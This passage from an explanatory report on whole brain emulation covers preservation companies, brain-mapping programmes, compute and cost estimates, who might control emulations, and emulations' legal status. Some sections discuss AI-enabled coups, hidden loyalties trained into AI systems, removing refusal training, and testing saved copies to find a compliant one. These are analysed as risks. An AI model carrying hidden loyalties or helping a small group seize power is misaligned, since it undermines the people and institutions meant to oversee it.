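Nectome's method first pumps in aldehydes, chemicals that fix the tissue, and then an antifreeze that lets the brain solidify like glass without forming ice. The company received $960,000 from a US government institute, $120,000 from the investor Y Combinator and an $80,000 prize. It then announced that it wanted to start the process on terminally ill people under anaesthetic, while they were dying. Ed Boyden, its collaborator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stopped working with it, and the university ended its contract.

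In a later draft paper, Nectome's co-founder Aurelia Song reported that the method preserved whole pig brains well enough to trace their connections. For a human brain, technicians would have to begin washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. In practice, the customer would need to arrange an assisted death with the company's staff waiting nearby.

Few people can meet that condition, and most brains now in storage are probably in worse shape. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan already holds more than 250 people, but it hoped to revive their bodies, and many will have waited much longer than 14 minutes. A preservation company could still matter a lot later. If someone learns to turn a scan into a working person, a firm with 5,000 well-preserved brains could offer 5,000 different people. Those people could not object, and the firm might have new owners by then.

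### American and Chinese public programmes

The American programme closest to emulation is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health began in 2023 with about $150 million over five years. It aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028 and to build what researchers need to map a whole one by 2033. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) warned that budget cuts and policy changes threatened many American research and training programmes, so the 2033 date is far from certain.

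The largest simulation is in China, where researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. It ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed. According to Asimov Press, the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells. The team also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The project shows that a public institution can gather enough chips for a simulation this large, but the model reveals almost nothing about how that author thinks.

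Neither state has announced a programme to copy a person, but a later project could use their work, as it will use the American maps of the mouse brain if the US government keeps funding them.

| Actor | Aim | Money | Result by late 2026 | What it would hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Emulate a mouse, then a human | Unclear | Fly brain model linked to a simulated body | Models and private linking code |
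| Carboncopies | Make emulation possible | Unclear | Test for reconstruction methods | Artificial test brains |
| Nectome | Preserve people for later emulation | About 1.2 million dollars in early support | Preserved pig brains | Brains to scan |
| E11 Bio | Cheaper maps of mouse brains | Unclear | Protein barcodes | Mapping methods and maps |
| Janelia and Google | Maps for research | Unclear | Male fly connectome | Public maps; Google also has tracing software and computers |
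| US BRAIN CONNECTS | Prepare to map a whole mouse brain | About 150 million dollars over five years | Scanning under way | Maps and equipment |
| Chinese public research | Medicine, cognition and brain-inspired computing | About 5 billion yuan planned for the China Brain Project's first five years | Fudan's 86-billion-neuron simulation | Models and computers |
| Allen Institute programme | Treat brain disease | 400 million dollars | Began in June 2026 | Open data on brain cells |
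| Stanford Digital Brain Project | Brain research and medicine | Undisclosed | Announced in November 2026 | Recordings of about 100 living people and an open model |
| Flourish | AI that uses less energy | 500 million dollars | Laboratory planned | Private brain data and AI models |

### Which of them could come first

A start-up could plausibly be first to emulate a fly or a fish. It can download the brain maps, and investors have just given Flourish several times the likely cost. A very well-funded company could also afford the billion dollars needed to emulate a mouse. Emulating a human would cost tens of billions, so a start-up would need a government or a much larger company to pay, and either would probably demand control in return. A small firm would also have to rent its computers, since Schons estimates that even a simple human model needs about 20,000 graphics chips. The owner of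 those chips could stop the emulation by ending the contract.

A state could pay for a human emulation by itself and fund the work for decades without a product to sell, which matters if the expected date moves towards the 2090s. But the Human Brain Project showed that governments can spend a great deal without getting what the founder promised. A state's particular advantage is that it can classify other groups' research, take over data centres on its territory and decide whether anyone may legally scan a dying volunteer. If a ministry ran the only emulation, it could educate that emulation for government work and copy it for the sensitive posts that worried Shulman.

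An open consortium would probably spread control most widely, but less than it promises. The fly map is small enough for a student to use, but running one human emulation would cost at least 175 million dollars a year by the 2026 estimate, so only governments and large companies could use a published human model. The consortium also might not publish everything. Stanford already plans "controlled access" for some of its data, which is reasonable when the data comes from identifiable people. If a scan contained someone's memories, a committee would have to decide who may run it, and would then hold much of the power that openness was meant to remove.

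Large AI companies already own the most expensive equipment, which is computing power. The largest have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s or more, so they could run several human emulations as soon as a model was ready. Google also has the tracing software, long experience of mapping fly brains, and a stake in Flourish through GV. It has neither a map of a human brain nor a way to predict each neuron's behaviour, and nothing in its published plans suggests it wants to copy a person. Its business gives it more reason to improve its AI with discoveries about how neurons learn than to emulate people.

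A large AI company working with a government would have the best chance of building a human emulation by 2050, because the government could provide money and legal access to human brains, and the company could provide software and computers. This combination would also be the hardest for anyone else to oversee, since the government would be regulating a project it partly owned.

### Where one of them could shut out the rest

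The scanning equipment could give the first developer a lasting advantage. Schons estimates that a first human map would cost about 100 billion dollars but each later one only tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. If a further scan cost 30 billion, the first developer could scan three more people for less than a rival would spend on its first. Few rivals would enter at that disadvantage, and whoever ran the equipment could choose whom to scan next. Cheaper microscopes would weaken this advantage, especially if several groups could buy them.

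Tracing software is a smaller obstacle. If Google refused to let a rival use PATHFINDER, the rival might have to pay for 80 times as much human correction. That expense could stop a mouse project and would certainly stop a human one. But Google probably could not keep everyone out for long, because E11's barcodes offer another way to trace neurons and other companies can train software on the public maps.

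The rule that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its structure might be the most valuable secret, especially if enough computing power already existed for whoever found it to start thousands of emulations at once. But the rule might fit on a single disk, so an employee could carry it out of the building. Rivals could also try to repeat the discovery on fish and flies, for which the brain maps and many of the recordings are already public, but that might take years.

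Human brains are easier to find than any of this, since a project needs only a few willing donors. A government can ban scanning people within its borders, but it can't stop a volunteer from travelling to a country that allows it, and a rival state might pay for the trip.

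## 2020 to 2026: AI takes the lead, and emulation becomes something AI might deliver

The companies with enough chips to run a human emulation bought them for AI. That AI, built without scanning a brain, now does much of the skilled work that Hanson expected copied people to do. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable sharply raised scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects, according to *AI #175*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

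Hanson had expected mathematics to be among the first jobs emulations took. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

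### What Hanson says now

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson put the chance that his analysis would usefully inform the future at 5 per cent or more. He later raised it to 80 per cent in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* and offered to bet on it at even odds. He expected AI to improve slowly because mental work and the programs that do it are extremely varied, and technologies of that kind usually spread one task at a time. He called it "pretty crazy" to expect one research team to find the key to AGI suddenly. He thought that emulation, by contrast, either works or doesn't, and that once it worked and became cheap, emulated people would take back many of the jobs that humans had lost to computers.

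AI developed partly as Hanson described. Several companies reached similar abilities at around the same time, through a long series of improvements. But the improvements came much faster than he expected, and AI was doing a great deal of skilled work while emulation research was still at the stage of the fly brain. Hanson had also argued that matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments in software, but AI companies have since invested on that scale.

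Hanson still gives his talk on *The Age of Em*, most recently at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026. His other writing now treats emulation as one possibility among several. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicts a jump in economic growth from AI, which might consist of brain emulations or something more alien. In *AI is Acceleration* (Hanson, 2026), he argues that owners can multiply AIs "(and ems)" very fast, so once AIs can replace nearly all human labour, wages should fall to what it costs to keep an AI running. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs.

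The argument about the copied lawyer also applies to competition from AI, with a worse result for the lawyer. Her emulation costs 20,000 a year to run. If an AI system can draft the same contracts for 200 a year, competition pushes the price of a year's legal work towards 200, and she loses her job along with the human lawyers she was supposed to replace.

### From superintelligent AI to the first emulation

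The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by djbinder, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, examines what emulation could still do in a world that already has AGI. Djbinder used Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing, and credits the appendices to Claude. The figures are therefore one person's AI-assisted estimates, but readers can check many of the steps.

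The author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before anyone could emulate a human without it. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could then take over the research. It could trace neurons and design experiments almost instantly. Experts needed three and a half hours per neuron to correct the tracings in one sample of human cortex. At that rate, correcting a whole brain by hand would take 300 billion hours, but the author expects AI to eliminate this work. Growing cells and treating tissue with chemicals would still take time.

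| Step | Time after superintelligent AI | What AI can't hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience | 3 to 12 months | Neurons grown in a laboratory take 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Test the whole method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Researchers have to scan a brain, run it and compare its behaviour with a mouse's |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

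Done one after another, these steps take 7 to 20 months. The memo's optimistic total is roughly six months, perhaps because the steps could overlap a little, and it says that more than twelve is easily possible.

The first step is the most uncertain. To learn how a neuron changes, researchers would grow one, stimulate it, fix it chemically and see which molecules had moved or multiplied. Each measurement destroys the neuron. A million measurements would cost about 100 million dollars, and 100 million would cost 5 to 10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. AI might instead simulate the molecules. Simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, though a superintelligent AI could probably improve the method. It would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulation's results.

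For the human scan, laboratories would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each, then expand, stain and photograph every block. This would occupy about 16,000 microscopes for a year, or 64,000 for three months. Manufacturers make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. The six-month schedule therefore requires a large, rapid increase in production, and the memo budgets about $10 billion for equipment.

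A mistake at this stage could be impossible to correct. If the team later finds that it failed to stain for an important protein, it can't scan the same person again. A careful project might first practise on several mice and then on monkeys, which would add months.

Even a successful emulation would need a long trial before anyone could rely on it. Someone would have to run it through a year of experience to find out whether it stays recognisably the same person for that long. This would take about ten weeks at five times human speed, which is roughly the practical maximum according to the memo. A government that wanted an emulated official to serve for a decade would need two years to run the equivalent test.

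### Two thousand emulations, or twenty

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The memo's estimate for running one emulation at human speed is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central figure of 20,000. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, all of them together could run 2,000 emulations at that central figure, and 1 per cent of them could run 20.

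The estimate starts with a fairly detailed model from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Updating every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98 per cent of which are for synapses. The fastest circuits on an H100 chip multiply large blocks of numbers, which suits AI but is little use for scattered synapses. Its ordinary circuits perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips.

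Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so in nearly every update nothing has happened. A program can leave a synapse alone until a pulse arrives, then calculate in one step how the synapse has changed since the last pulse. By the memo's estimate, this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and rounding the numbers more coarsely doubles each chip's speed. Even with some extra work for plasticity, the total falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, which about 2,300 to 7,700 chips could handle.

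But the chips must hold the state of every synapse in memory, including the idle ones. The memo puts this at 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so memory, rather than speed, determines how many chips are needed.

The central figure of 20,000 chips looks too low for an emulation that can learn. Three petabytes would fill 37,500 chips, while 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, or about nine bytes per synapse. With lower-precision numbers, the memo's estimate is ten bytes for a synapse without long-term plasticity, and plasticity roughly doubles the requirement. So 20,000 chips would suit an emulation that can't form new long-term memories, unless engineers find a way to halve the memory requirement again. For an emulation that can, the top of the range is a better guess.

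The figure of 40 million chips comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. It predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated the number at a little over 15 million and found it was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, so 40 million is reasonable. However, H100-equivalents measure processing power, while an emulation mostly needs memory. Nvidia's later H200 chip has the same processing power as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so a stock of H200s could hold about three-quarters more emulations.

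Other assumptions could change the result far more:

| Assumption | H100-equivalents per emulation | Emulations on all 40 million | Emulations on 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's central figure | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Enough memory for long-term plasticity | 42,500 | 940 | 9 |
| The same, if every chip is an H200 | 24,000 | 1,660 | 16 |
| Chemical concentrations inside each neuron, at the 10^25 operations a second of level 6 in the 2008 roadmap | About 150 billion | 0 | 0 |
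| A thousandfold saving from imitation | 20 | 2 million | 20,000 |

The last row refers to *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller network to imitate a larger system. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match what a brain does, hundreds of times fewer than the emulation uses. According to the memo, a small network could probably learn to predict an emulation's next few seconds. It is much less clear that one could learn how a person's beliefs change over years, since producing the training examples might require running the emulation for years. A distilled copy would be a simulation, not an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

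Speed is more tightly limited than numbers. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and the chips synchronize after each one. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, and updating the neurons takes about 11. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update. Extra chips could share the updating, but at a hundred times human speed a step would last about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return.

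On this hardware, Salamon and Shulman's four-year lead would give emulated researchers 20 years to think instead of 4,000. This speed limit might not apply to other kinds of machine. BrainScaleS, an experimental system at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits to run small networks at least a thousand times faster than living tissue, though nobody has built anything like a whole brain that way.

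### Who would be worth emulating

At two dollars per chip per hour, an emulation on 20,000 chips costs 40,000 dollars an hour, while a senior professional costs about 200. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost 8,000 dollars, 40 times the professional's rate. By the memo's estimate, a language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, and an emulation would cost roughly a million times more. Cheaper chips would lower both costs without changing the ratio between them.

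In Hanson's scenario, employers and lenders decided whom to copy, and they looked for the most productive people. But nobody would finance 350 million dollars a year of computing to run a copied lawyer who earns 100,000. If AI does the productive work, the decision passes to whoever owns the chips and can afford to use 20,000 of them on an emulation that will never earn back its cost. The person copied might be a head of state who wants to go on governing, a dying company founder, or a scientist the owner admires.

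The leading AI developer would be in the best position to make that choice. Its AI could finish the neuroscience, and its data centres could run the result. With 1 per cent of ten million H100-equivalents, it could run five emulated people. If the memo is right that AI would supersede most of what researchers learn beforehand, the groups now working on emulation would have less to bargain with than they might expect. A completed map of a mouse brain would help only if the scan had happened to capture the right molecules.

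All this assumes that the AI still does what its owner wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate dangers. To reduce the danger of human takeover, they propose spreading data centres and chip factories across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They also argue that some agreements, such as promises to share power, are feasible only before AI transforms research. If emulation arrives a year after superintelligent AI, people may have settled who controls the chips before they have to decide whom to scan.

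The memo considers one way emulations might arrive in time to influence the AI transition. Governments would agree to halt AI development, perhaps after a scare, but allow work on emulation to continue. The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and a 10 per cent chance that world politics would then permit such a halt, for a combined chance of 1 per cent.

Money spent on emulation now would help only if it brought the first emulation forward from just after the halt collapsed to just before. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and early funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is then about:

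Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h = 1/T, meaning the halt lasts on average as long as the work takes. The author estimates that 100 million dollars saves 0.3 months, or about nine days. If T is 12 months, the chance is at most 0.9 per cent, but they use 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent and by a generous ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe gives the memo's benefit of three chances in a million.

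If both 10 per cent guesses were 50 per cent, the benefit would be 25 times larger but still small, because a hundred million dollars buys so few days. Such a halt would also change who controls emulation, since the governments enforcing it would have to decide what the large data centres could run.

### The argument passes to AI

Writers on copied workers shifted gradually from emulated people to AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) was still mainly about people. It described computer simulations of particular humans, with the simulations living in virtual environments. In a companion essay, he argued that copying these digital people would speed up growth. For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which increased the food supply and so supported more people. That loop broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer.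 Copying would restore it, because a richer economy could immediately make more researchers.

An AI that can do research would create the same feedback loop without copying anybody. In his wider series of essays, Karnofsky treated that kind of AI as the more likely route to explosive economic growth, and digital people as something it might then invent. This reversed Hanson's order, in which emulations came first and then built AGI.

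Arguments about how a political order could become permanent also shifted from emulation to AGI. In 2010, Carl Shulman had argued that loyal emulated copies of a person could staff a state. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

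Their institution would store its aims as digital files, with error correction and many copies in different places, so that no accident could slowly corrupt them. AI systems would carry out those aims. If a system's goals seemed to drift, the institution could compare the system with a saved version and restore that version. The institution would also need enough economic and military power that no outsider could overthrow it.

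Emulation has a smaller part in this plan. Written rules can't cover every case, so a founder could leave an emulation of herself for the institution to restart and consult whenever a new question came up. A sufficiently well-trained AI might do the same job. Either way, the plan works only if the AI systems reliably pursue the aims they are given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), described a much nearer danger, that a small group could seize power because AI can replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup has always needed. A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys only him. A few people at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a system that other institutions then adopt. Or one group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, strategy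 or weapons design.

This is Shulman's worry about loyal copies with most of the obstacles removed, because it doesn't require a brain scan, a willing volunteer or 20,000 chips for each guard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful abilities.

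### Copied people and copied AI

For a ruler or an employer who could have either, the two kinds of copy differ in ways that mostly favour AI.

| | Copied person | Copied AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for one copy | 10,000 to 40,000 | About 8 to 16 for a leading model, by the memo's estimate |
| Source of loyalty | One person's life, then selection and testing | Training by the developer |
| Refusing orders | Likely sometimes, for human reasons | Depends largely on what the developer trained it to refuse |
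| Claim to rights | Strong, if it remembers being a citizen | Disputed |
| Inspection | Familiar psychology, almost no tools for reading the software | Unfamiliar psychology, better tools |

AI makes it much easier to keep copies loyal, as Shulman's scheme requires. His operator had to find someone who accepted deletion, then replace each copy before experience could change it. A language model ordinarily starts each new conversation from the same trained state. A model working as a guard would therefore not remember a prisoner it had pitied the day before, unless its developer had given it a lasting memory or trained it again.

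The developer still can't be sure what goals the training produced, whereas an emulation should start with the goals of someone people have known for years. According to the memo, this advantage probably wouldn't survive the copying. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, lack of sleep interferes with memory, and a change in a single protein can affect how a person thinks. If the rules for changing synapses were slightly wrong, the emulation might gradually change, as someone does after years on a drug. The author thinks the result could easily be someone "effectively drunk or insane", even if the volunteer had thirty years of good behaviour.

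Both emulations and AI models could have hidden loyalties. A volunteer can conceal her beliefs until after the scan, and engineers can conceal what they trained into a model. But if an army, a police force and a ministry all use the same AI, one hidden loyalty affects all three. Emulations would be too expensive to fill more than a few posts, at least until they became much cheaper to run.

A copied person is more likely than an AI to refuse an order, which is a drawback for an employer but can protect other people. If a general tells an emulated officer to fire on a crowd, she may think of her family, her oath or the trial that could follow. An AI officer might refuse more reliably if its developer trained it to reject unlawful orders and nobody removed that training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI this way, but whoever controls the training can also undo it.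 Removing an emulation's conscience would probably be harder, because nobody knows where in the brain to look, but a ruler could instead test candidates until he found one who obeyed.

Rights would make emulations less attractive to such a ruler. An emulated woman would remember her wedding and her bank account, and her children might demand that the law recognise her. An AI has no relatives to campaign for it, and people disagree about whether it feels anything. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a tension between preventing AI from threatening people and treating it well if it merits moral concern. Emulation makes this tension hard to ignore, because restarting a program 10,000 times to see which bribe it takes is a sensible safety test, but doing the same to a person would be horrible. An owner who wants to avoid the question has a reason to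 choose AI, since fewer people would call it a person.

Sources disagree about whether emulations would be easier to understand than other AI. 80,000 Hours suggests they might be, because people have so much experience of human minds. The memo takes the opposite view, because researchers can already see far more of what goes on inside language models than inside brains, and by the time emulations exist they will have put much more effort into designing and testing language models.

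Both views are partly right. A psychologist could interview an emulation and notice when the emulation was evasive, using skills that might mislead the psychologist if applied to an AI. But if the emulation lied well, the psychologist would need to detect the lie in the activity of 86 billion neurons. An operator could record all of that activity, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain, but would have to develop methods to interpret it. AI researchers have spent years on the equivalent problem and still get incomplete answers.

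### A ruler who does not die

Cost matters much less to someone who wants only one emulation. A dictator who already has AI to run his police and economy doesn't need a million copied officials, but an emulation of him could keep running after he dies. Most states and the richest individuals could afford a single emulation at 350 million dollars a year.

Caplan had identified succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. AI guards loyal to one man make this problem worse in some ways, because somebody has to tell them whom to obey after he dies, and his heirs, his generals and the engineers who maintain the system would all want to decide. An emulation would let the guards go on obeying him. He could arrange the scan for the last days of his life, when he would have little to lose by it.

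He could instead have an AI study his speeches and decisions and rule in his name. That would be far cheaper and would avoid the risk of a botched emulation going mad in office. It might satisfy a ruler who cared only about his policies, but it wouldn't satisfy one who wanted to keep ruling in person. His sworn followers might also accept his emulation more readily than an AI trained to sound like him.

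The same motive could lead people with no political ambitions to want emulation. A patient with a fatal illness would want to survive even if AI could do her emulation's work more cheaply. If running costs fell a thousandfold, to about $350,000 a year, some families would pay a company for a relative's survival even if emulations did no useful work. The company would have great power over the people it emulated, because it would shut down anyone who fell behind on payments.

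An emulated ruler would be in much the same position. He could no longer leave the building, and he would depend on whoever supplied the power and maintained the chips he ran on. If they also had his saved states, they could test him as Shulman's operator tests a guard. They could present a plan to several copies of him and put the one that approved it in office. That copy would not know that the others had refused.

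## 2014 to 2026: Rules for people who can be copied

Current law probably wouldn't stop an emulated ruler's engineers from testing copies of him until they found one that agreed with them. No country appears to have a law about emulations, so courts would have to apply existing rules for human remains, software, personal data or AI to the first emulation. Those rules differ widely on what an owner may do.

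Philosophers have gone further than legislatures. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) tentatively suggests that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. It adds that equal status doesn't always require identical rules. A voting law that is fair among people who can't copy themselves could let a single emulation decide an election by copying itself.

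### Who may be scanned

Because scanning destroys the brain, a laboratory that scanned a healthy volunteer would commit homicide in most countries, even with her written consent. Brain donation after death is legal and fairly common. Nearly every American state has adopted some form of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults leave their bodies to research and usually lets relatives donate the body if the dead person never refused. The Human Tissue Act 2004, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, also requires consent from the person or someone close to them, and neither act mentions emulation.

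Assisted dying could shorten the delay between death and preservation. In Oregon the patient must take the drug herself, so preservation staff would presumably have to wait until she died. Doctors in Belgium, the Netherlands and Canada may end a patient's life at her request, and surgeons there already remove organs from some of these patients after death. A laboratory could ask to take a brain under a similar arrangement.

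*The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (Cerullo, 2016) argued that doctors should regard chemical preservation as a life-saving procedure and let patients choose it. The argument is persuasive for someone who has already chosen an assisted death and loses nothing by adding preservation. It is much weaker for a patient who would have to die months early, because nobody has revived a preserved brain as an emulation and no doctor could tell her the odds.

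Consent to "research" is also a poor basis for emulation. A widower might donate his wife's brain to a study of dementia, and decades later a laboratory might use the tissue to run an emulation with her memories. Donation forms could include separate consent for scanning the brain, running an emulation, copying it and transferring it to a new owner, since a donor who would happily agree to a scan might be horrified by a transfer.

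Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the problem of withdrawing consent with the Human Genome Project, whose donors could not remove their DNA sequences from the public database. Withdrawal is harder still with an emulation, because once it is running, honoring the donor's change of mind would mean deleting somebody who may want to live. The donor can therefore decide whether an emulation should be created, but after that the emulation needs a say in what happens to it.

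A scan would also reveal the secrets of everyone the donor knew well. Feygin and colleagues suggest seeking the consent of close relatives too. If that consent were compulsory, an estranged brother could stop a dying woman from being scanned. A better rule would restrict what anyone may read from her memories, which would protect the brother's privacy without giving him a veto.

### Who chooses the first person

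Feygin and colleagues propose a worldwide search for volunteers aged 21 to 65. They would exclude people with serious brain injuries, convictions for violence or any of several psychiatric diagnoses. Applicants would fill out long questionnaires, and the finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project's resources allowed, partly so the researchers could see how they normally behave. The finalists would also have time to back out.

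This plan seems to assume that the donor survives the scan, since it includes support for the rest of her life. If scanning is destructive, a healthy 40-year-old could not legally take part. Most eligible donors would be dying or already dead, and many would be over 65 or have illnesses that affect the brain. The choice of the first donor may depend less on character than on who dies where a team is ready.

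Feygin and colleagues favour someone kind, fairly passive and averse to conflict, but this personality carries risks. Hanson thought investors would look for pliable people because they would accept low pay. A person who dislikes conflict may also find it hard to refuse an improper order, so a record of saying no to powerful people might be a better qualification for an emulation that someone else controls.

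Their most useful rule bars project staff and their relatives from being chosen. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule because staff might have felt pressure to donate. In an emulation project, it would also stop a founder from choosing himself. But Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate a whole team of AI safety researchers first, and these researchers are among the people most likely to work for such a project or know those who do. They reject a popular election but don't say who should appoint the selectors.

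A generic emulation, built from many brains, would avoid having to choose one person to emulate but make consent harder to interpret. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. Although the volunteers agreed to be scanned, Emma is not any of them and never agreed to anything herself.

### What existing laws cover

None of the laws below mentions whole brain emulation, and UNESCO's recommendation sets no rules for it. The last column is therefore interpretation.

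| Text | What it covers | Possible effect on an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, amended in 2021 | Brain activity and information from it | Might protect a donor's recordings and perhaps her scan |
| Colorado's privacy law, amended in 2024 | Biological data used to identify people, including measurements of nervous system activity | Might protect recordings, but probably not a map of a dead brain |
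| California's privacy law, amended in 2024 | Measurements of the activity of a consumer's nervous system | Same as Colorado |
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, 2025 | Non-binding advice to governments on consent, privacy and other matters | Could guide rules for donors |
| Laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) | Legal personhood, which they deny to AI | Might prevent an emulation from owning property or suing |
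| EU AI Act, 2024 | Machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs | Would probably include a working emulation |

The two American privacy laws define neural data in terms of the activity of a nervous system. A connectome made from dead tissue records structure, so it may fall outside both definitions, even though it is the most revealing brain data anyone could collect. Legislators wrote the definitions with headsets and implants in mind. They could close the gap by adding scans of the brain's structure and saying how long the protection lasts after death.

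Privacy law can also require deletion. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. Such an order gives people back control of their recordings, but it might kill someone if applied to a running emulation. A law that treats emulations only as data about their originals would therefore give the emulations very little protection.

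Laws that deny personhood to AI could also deny it to emulations before anyone has considered whether they should have it. Idaho's one-sentence law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. It doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a judge could reasonably decide that a copied human mind is not AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would leave less room for that interpretation, because it defines AI as any software or machine capable of simulating humanlike thinking. It would also forbid AI to own property, run a company or marry.

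The EU's definition would probably cover an emulation too, since it runs on a machine, acts with some autonomy and turns inputs into decisions. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, so a company that used an emulation for this would have to let a human supervisor stop it. The rule is sensible for ordinary recruitment software, but an emulated recruiter would have reason to fear it. The Act exempts systems that developers make and use only for scientific research, so it might not apply in the laboratory where people first test and alter emulations.

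### Who owns the file

American law gives the donor a weak claim to the scan. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), doctors had used a patient's cells to develop a profitable cell line. The California Supreme Court held that the patient did not own the cells once they had left his body, though his doctor should have told him about the commercial interest. By analogy, a donor's family might be able to sue a laboratory that hid its plans, but not get the scan back.

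The laboratory's own claim to an emulation might be weaker than it expects. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeals court refused copyright to digital models of cars because the modellers had tried to copy the cars faithfully and added nothing original. An emulation is the same kind of copy. If courts followed that case, the laboratory could protect the scan as a trade secret, but it might have little claim against strangers who used the file after a leak. It could still hold copyright in the software that runs the file, or patents on the scanning method.

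If the emulation counts as a person, nobody can own her. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as exercising the powers of ownership over a person, and a company has those powers over its software. The Thirteenth Amendment to the American constitution bans slavery without specifying who can be a slave. But when campaigners sued on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, a federal court ruled in 2012 that the amendment protects only humans. An emulation's lawyers would argue that she is human in every way that matters to slavery. If they won, a state law like Idaho's could not override the constitution.

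Self-ownership also creates problems. An emulated engineer who sold a copy of herself would also be selling the skills, memories and passwords of every other copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights in their intellectual property and reputation, and that the law may have to limit what a single copy can sell. A family of copies could then manage its skills as a partnership does. The law would need to give each copy some way to leave, because otherwise the family could in effect own its members.

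Until courts recognise emulations, a trust could hold the hardware for them. Many American states allow a trust with no human beneficiary, such as one for the care of a grave, usually for up to 21 years. A dying patient might leave money in trust to run her emulation and name a human to take the trustee to court if necessary. This would protect the emulation better than a subscription with the company that scanned her, but only while the money lasted.

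Ordinary property law would be a poor fit for stolen emulations. Police who find stolen software can erase it. If they found 500 stolen copies of a surgeon, erasing them might be mass killing, and returning them to their owner would make little sense if nobody may own them. Bostrom and Shulman compare this kind of piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. On this view, the police would have to treat the 500 copies as victims, and someone would have to pay to run them. A Gizmodo report on a talk by Sandberg also lists illegal copying, erasure, editing and loss of privacy among the problems emulations would face.

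### Is a copy bound by its original's promises?

A surgeon signs a five-year contract with a hospital, and then the hospital scans her and starts a thousand copies. If each copy must honour the contract, the hospital gets 5,000 years of work from one signature. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation is legally responsible for a contract it had no part in signing, but leave the question open.

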